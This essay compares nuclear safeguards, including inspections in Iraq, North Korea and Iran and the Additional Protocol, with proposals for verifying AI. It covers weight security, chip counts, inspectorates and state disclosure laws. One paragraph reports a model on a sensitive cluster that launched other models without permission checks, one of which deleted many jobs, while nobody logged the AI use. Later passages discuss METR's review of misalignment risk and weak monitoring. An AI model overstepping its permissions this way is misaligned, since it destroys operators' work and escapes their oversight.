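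A developer can end access to a model it hosts, but it can't recall a published file of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a digital key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but never to its weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights at the start, they would have had the file for about two weeks by then, and cutting off their access would not have removed their copy.

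Governments can also withdraw access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 days after the model's public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order was an export-control directive that cited national security. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but blocks more kinds of request, and only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. An inventory of files could not distinguish the two, so a regulator would need to know the conditions of access as well as where the weights are.

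The effectiveness of those conditions depends on how well the company supervises itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for all the contractors who supplied human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. It could not have done this search if the weights had been stolen, because the thief would have had the transcripts.

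The arrangement does not restrict the developer. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it externally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests this may be because the model is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Keeping it internal means fewer people can misuse it, but it also gives outsiders fewer chances to test it or notice what it is doing.

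Company rules are often looser for internal use. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released to outside customers, but not before employees use it. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies should have controls that even their chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's present monitoring has gaps. The August report describes an employee who gave a model an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's use of AI. The model started several other models without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

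A state that made a bomb from declared uranium-233 would leave a shortfall in its material accounts. A company that used its own model for a forbidden purpose would still have all the weights afterwards, having used up only time on its chips.

### The chips needed to run a copy

A stolen or published model is useless without hardware, so counting chips might still limit what people can do with it. The minimum follows from memory, because the chips running a model normally have to hold all its weights. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes. For a model with a trillion weights, such as Mistral's Large 4, the arithmetic is as follows:

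| Storage per weight | Total size | H100 chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 25 | 4 |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 13 | 2 |
| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 7 | 1 |

Storing each weight in less space usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so these are lower bounds. One or two such servers are expensive for an individual but affordable for a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group, and people can also rent them. By comparison, a training run of 10²⁵ operations occupies about 3,200 such chips for 90 days.

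A registry designed to detect training runs would miss most people running a finished model. To find them, inspectors would have to track chips in groups of eight, including those sold before the registry began. Shavit expected those older chips to matter less for training as faster ones appeared, but they can still run a model. At half a byte per weight, 100,000 H100s could run about 12,000 copies of a trillion-weight model.

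Hardware limits the scale of misuse more than it limits access. A model running on one server can help a small group plan an attack, but a state that wanted millions of copies running at once would need large data centres, which inspectors have a better chance of finding. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given ability halves about every eight months, and expects some capable models to shrink as well. The hardware limit may therefore loosen, as future models may match those that need a server today while running on much less hardware.

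## Whether inspectors would be let in and would find undeclared work

Counting chips and sealing servers works only at sites that inspectors know about and may enter. Nuclear inspectors have done well at the sites that states declared. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of safeguards written for the US Department of Energy, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) found no significant diversion of nuclear material under a Non-Proliferation Treaty agreement. Baker later reached the same conclusion. The serious failures involved buildings and material that a state had not declared.

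### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who led one of the teams that later searched Tuwaitha, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings, some next to the inspected ones, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was also building larger secret plants elsewhere in the country.

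The inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings. The standard agreement normally confined them to "strategic points", agreed places inside declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but Rosenthal and colleagues explain that officials came to see such inspections as confrontational and to be requested only with a compelling case. At least one government suspected a site called Tarmiya before the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up even if that government had told it.

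Iraq did not have to report some of this work. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore, but the concentrate was not yet pure enough for the full accounting rules to apply. Its workshops made enrichment equipment without handling any nuclear material. It had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could be well into building several large plants before it had to report them.

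Iraq also broke the rules by hiding nuclear material, though accounts differ on how much. According to Thorne, Iraq had never reported nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, some of it imported from Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues say Iraq properly declared the large imports from those two countries.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, but Iraqi officials still obstructed them. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found stripped buildings, burned records and debris apparently scattered to hide earlier work. Its best clue was that Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, had a far larger power supply than that work would explain. Iraq refused the second team entry to a military camp where it had taken enrichment equipment, and by the time the team got in three days later, the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced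 at another camp. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

Iraq admitted to its enrichment work within days but kept other secrets for years. Inspectors had been searching for four years when Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Iraq released considerably more information after he left.

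Inspectors caught North Korea hiding work under an ordinary safeguards agreement. In 1992, it said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant pointed to several. The United States then supplied satellite images of two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb*, a critical paper from an American think tank, fairly argues that inspectors could uncover Iraq's programme only because that country had lost a war.

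The IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two structures. North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council, which could not make it comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now monitors the country mainly by satellite.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA and its members spent 1991 to 1997 working out a remedy for the gaps that Iraq had exposed. The result was the Additional Protocol, which changes the standard agreement in several ways:

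| Subject | Standard agreement, as applied in Iraq | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Agreed points inside declared facilities | All buildings on the site |
| Elsewhere in the country | Special inspections only | Access to resolve a question or an inconsistency |
| Mines and early processing | Little information and no routine access | Information and access |
| Making specialised equipment | No duty to report | Reports on listed activities |
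| Exporting specialised equipment | No duty to report | Reports on listed items |

Inspectors can also sample air, water, soil or dust outside declared facilities, because nuclear work tends to leave particles behind. The protocol also explicitly covers research to develop ways of processing waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026).

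Governments weakened the protocol to limit its cost to industry. Its lists leave out dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses, and nobody systematically verifies the export reports. The nuclear-weapon states also chose how much to accept. The United States accepted every measure, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. China's protocol therefore gives inspectors little basis to look for undeclared thorium work that is purely domestic.

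By the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. Xinhua reported that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states that year. The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals. Madden reported that Aparo, the head of safeguards, said the agency was operating under more financial strain than ever.

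The IAEA draws two kinds of conclusion from this work. The stronger, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The weaker covers only declared material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force, compared with 72 and 60 in 2021. Almost thirty years after governments agreed on the protocol, the agency can rule out undeclared work in only slightly more than half of the states that have accepted it.

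### Iran's missing uranium

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material they have already measured. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors and now says it cannot provide information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

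The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. If the whole stock was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency normally aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for seventeen months.

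Iran said in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again later that month. An interim peace accord in June seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the accord required them, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them.

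The dispute was still unresolved in November. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant.

Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi has said he believes much of the most highly enriched uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at an entrance,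 but they cannot replace a measurement of what is inside.

Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing. It had signed the protocol but never ratified it, and had agreed to apply it under a 2015 nuclear deal that later broke down. So the agency lost its means of looking for undeclared work before it lost most of its access to declared material.

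The bombing points to a risk in declaring AI sites, since a government that discloses the location of its largest data centres also tells its rivals what to attack. These accounts contain no evidence that Iran's declarations helped anyone choose targets, but a cautious government may be reluctant to disclose anyway. The worry is especially relevant to the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects.

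### Short notice at declared sites

A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would give inspectors some of the access that the Additional Protocol provides. Saudi Arabia has a standard safeguards agreement but has not signed the protocol. Under the proposed terms, inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with at least two hours' notice if they were already there, or 24 hours' notice otherwise, but would have no right to make such visits elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported in November 2026 that US lawmakers had yet to approve the deal.

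In Iraq, terms like these would have opened the other buildings at Tuwaitha to inspectors, but not Tarmiya or the other secret plants. Under the Saudi text, enrichment and reprocessing will happen only on covered sites, but inspectors would have few means of checking this. Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory", but acknowledged that the Additional Protocol provides more access. He is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the support or acquiescence of the United States to win.

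An AI agreement could easily end up with similar terms, because governments and companies would more readily accept inspections limited to data centres they had declared. Inspectors could then confirm what the declared chips were doing, but finding hidden ones would depend on satellites, customs records and informants.

### What states received in return

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the first proposal for controlling atomic energy, concluded in 1946 that inspection alone could not provide security if countries owned and ran their own dangerous plants. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were watching, and few capable scientists would want such a dreary job. It proposed that an international authority own the dangerous materials and run the plants. Discovering anyone else mining uranium or building such a plant would then be a warning, whatever reason they gave.

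*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended controlling thorium as well as uranium, to compensate for mistakes in controlling uranium. A country that obtained some leaked uranium could use it to turn thorium into explosive material. The report also noted that uranium and thorium sometimes occur in the same deposits. Today's safeguards on thorium are much looser.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to foreign control over its industry. It also wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, whereas the United States meant to keep its bombs until the control system was working. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went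 no further without Soviet agreement.

The system that governments eventually accepted left materials and plants in national hands. President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency, and the IAEA began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made the exchange more explicit. States without nuclear weapons would renounce them and accept inspectors in return for access to peaceful technology. The Heritage Foundation objects that by promoting this technology, the IAEA may inadvertently help some countries gain the expertise to make weapons. An AI agency that shared advanced models or chips as a reward would face the same objection.

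The exchange also appealed most to countries that needed outside help. Belfield's plan to offer chips in return for inspection has the same limitation. It might influence a country that imports all its advanced chips, but the United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, need such an offer least. As nuclear-weapon states, they never had to accept full nuclear safeguards either.

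They would need a different reason to let inspectors in, most likely reciprocity. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into their missile bases because each wanted to see what the other was doing. Rosenthal and colleagues think states without nuclear weapons would not have approved the Additional Protocol if the nuclear-weapon states had refused all of its measures.

### Who would inspect AI

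At a two-day event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in who carries out inspections. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It separates inspections that states carry out on each other from those carried out by a body the treaty creates or by an existing organisation.

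In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for treaties among many countries. A shared inspectorate removes the need to organise hundreds of mutual visits, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

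Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many countries would need a new inspectorate. They would model it on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which has experience of working with industry, and on the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. The new body would continuously monitor electricity data, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing use, and information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the monitoring showed something odd or a member state requested an inspection.

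Some visits would begin automatically when the data crossed an agreed limit, so that no government would have to accuse another. States have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally, and automatic visits are meant to avoid this problem. The IAEA's reluctance to demand special inspections before 1991 suggests that the problem is real. The limit would be difficult to choose, because a data centre's electricity use may jump when a product becomes popular, and an inspectorate that sent a team every time would soon lose support.

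The database is a weaker guide to an agreement mainly between the United States and China. In the study's figures, the parties to a two-country agreement nearly always inspect each other. Every clause it found that forbids interfering with satellite surveillance and similar national methods, or hiding things from them, was also in a two-country agreement. A US-Chinese agreement might therefore begin with American and Chinese inspectors and add an international body later. The study is also a short exercise with a small set of treaties, and it counts what negotiators chose but does not measure how well those choices worked.

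Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that AI would be harder to inspect than weapons, partly because it is dual use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can test for sarin.

Pay is another problem, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying the 232 people in Shavit's estimate at those industry rates would cost between $116 million and $696 million a year. Technicians can check serial numbers and seals for less, but an inspectorate would need some experts to judge whether a training record was plausible, and companies would keep trying to hire those experts.

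The last warning is that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, whereas the procedures for chemical weapons inspections have largely lasted since 1997. The Additional Protocol was approved about six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, enough time for three to twelve such cycles. An AI treaty would need a way to update its technical rules without returning to every national legislature. The Additional Protocol allows this to a limited extent, because the IAEA's board can amend its lists of activities and equipment on expert advice.

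### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

A company or government is more likely to admit inspectors if they cannot carry away its secrets. One way to protect those secrets is to inspect only what leaves a building. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks coming out of its gate for banned missiles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Neither group needed to know how the other side's production line worked.

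IAEA inspectors have to enter facilities, so the agency protects sensitive information in other ways. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see as long as they can still answer the question they came to resolve. The agency must also protect the confidential information it receives, including commercial secrets. Its rules for doing so must cover staff employment conditions and what happens after a breach, and its board must approve them. Such rules would be especially important for AI, because the pay gap between inspectorates and AI companies gives a departing inspector a strong reason to join a competitor of a company they have just inspected.

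The published methods for checking chips and training runs differ in how much they reveal. Inspectors can match serial numbers or check the cables between groups of chips without seeing any software. Hashes keep an operator's records private, but someone still has to test those records. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would repeat part of the declared work. The inspector would then need to learn only whether the results matched.

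Nobody has yet shown that such a data centre would keep secrets from a determined government. In any case, no technical method can hide how much computing power a country has from an inspector whose job is to count its chips, and that is one of the military secrets Daley worries about.

### What AI companies already have to disclose

The nearest existing rules are American state laws, and none of them resembles a safeguards agreement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

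| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

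New York has opened registration for developers, and its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, but neither deadline helps if the company fails to notice the incident or recognise it as critical.

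The published frameworks and incident reports are like a state's declaration to the IAEA, but no inspector checks them. Of these duties, California's whistleblower protection is the most useful for discovering undeclared work, because an employee may know about a project the company has not disclosed. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer.

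Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. How much the auditors learn will depend on what the companies show them. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a voluntary review published in October 2026, gives some idea of the difference this can make. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

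METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is closer to the IAEA's weaker conclusion than to its broader one, because METR found no reason to reject the company's claim but could not vouch for the methods behind it.

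METR also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than an auditor would have concluded from the public evidence alone.
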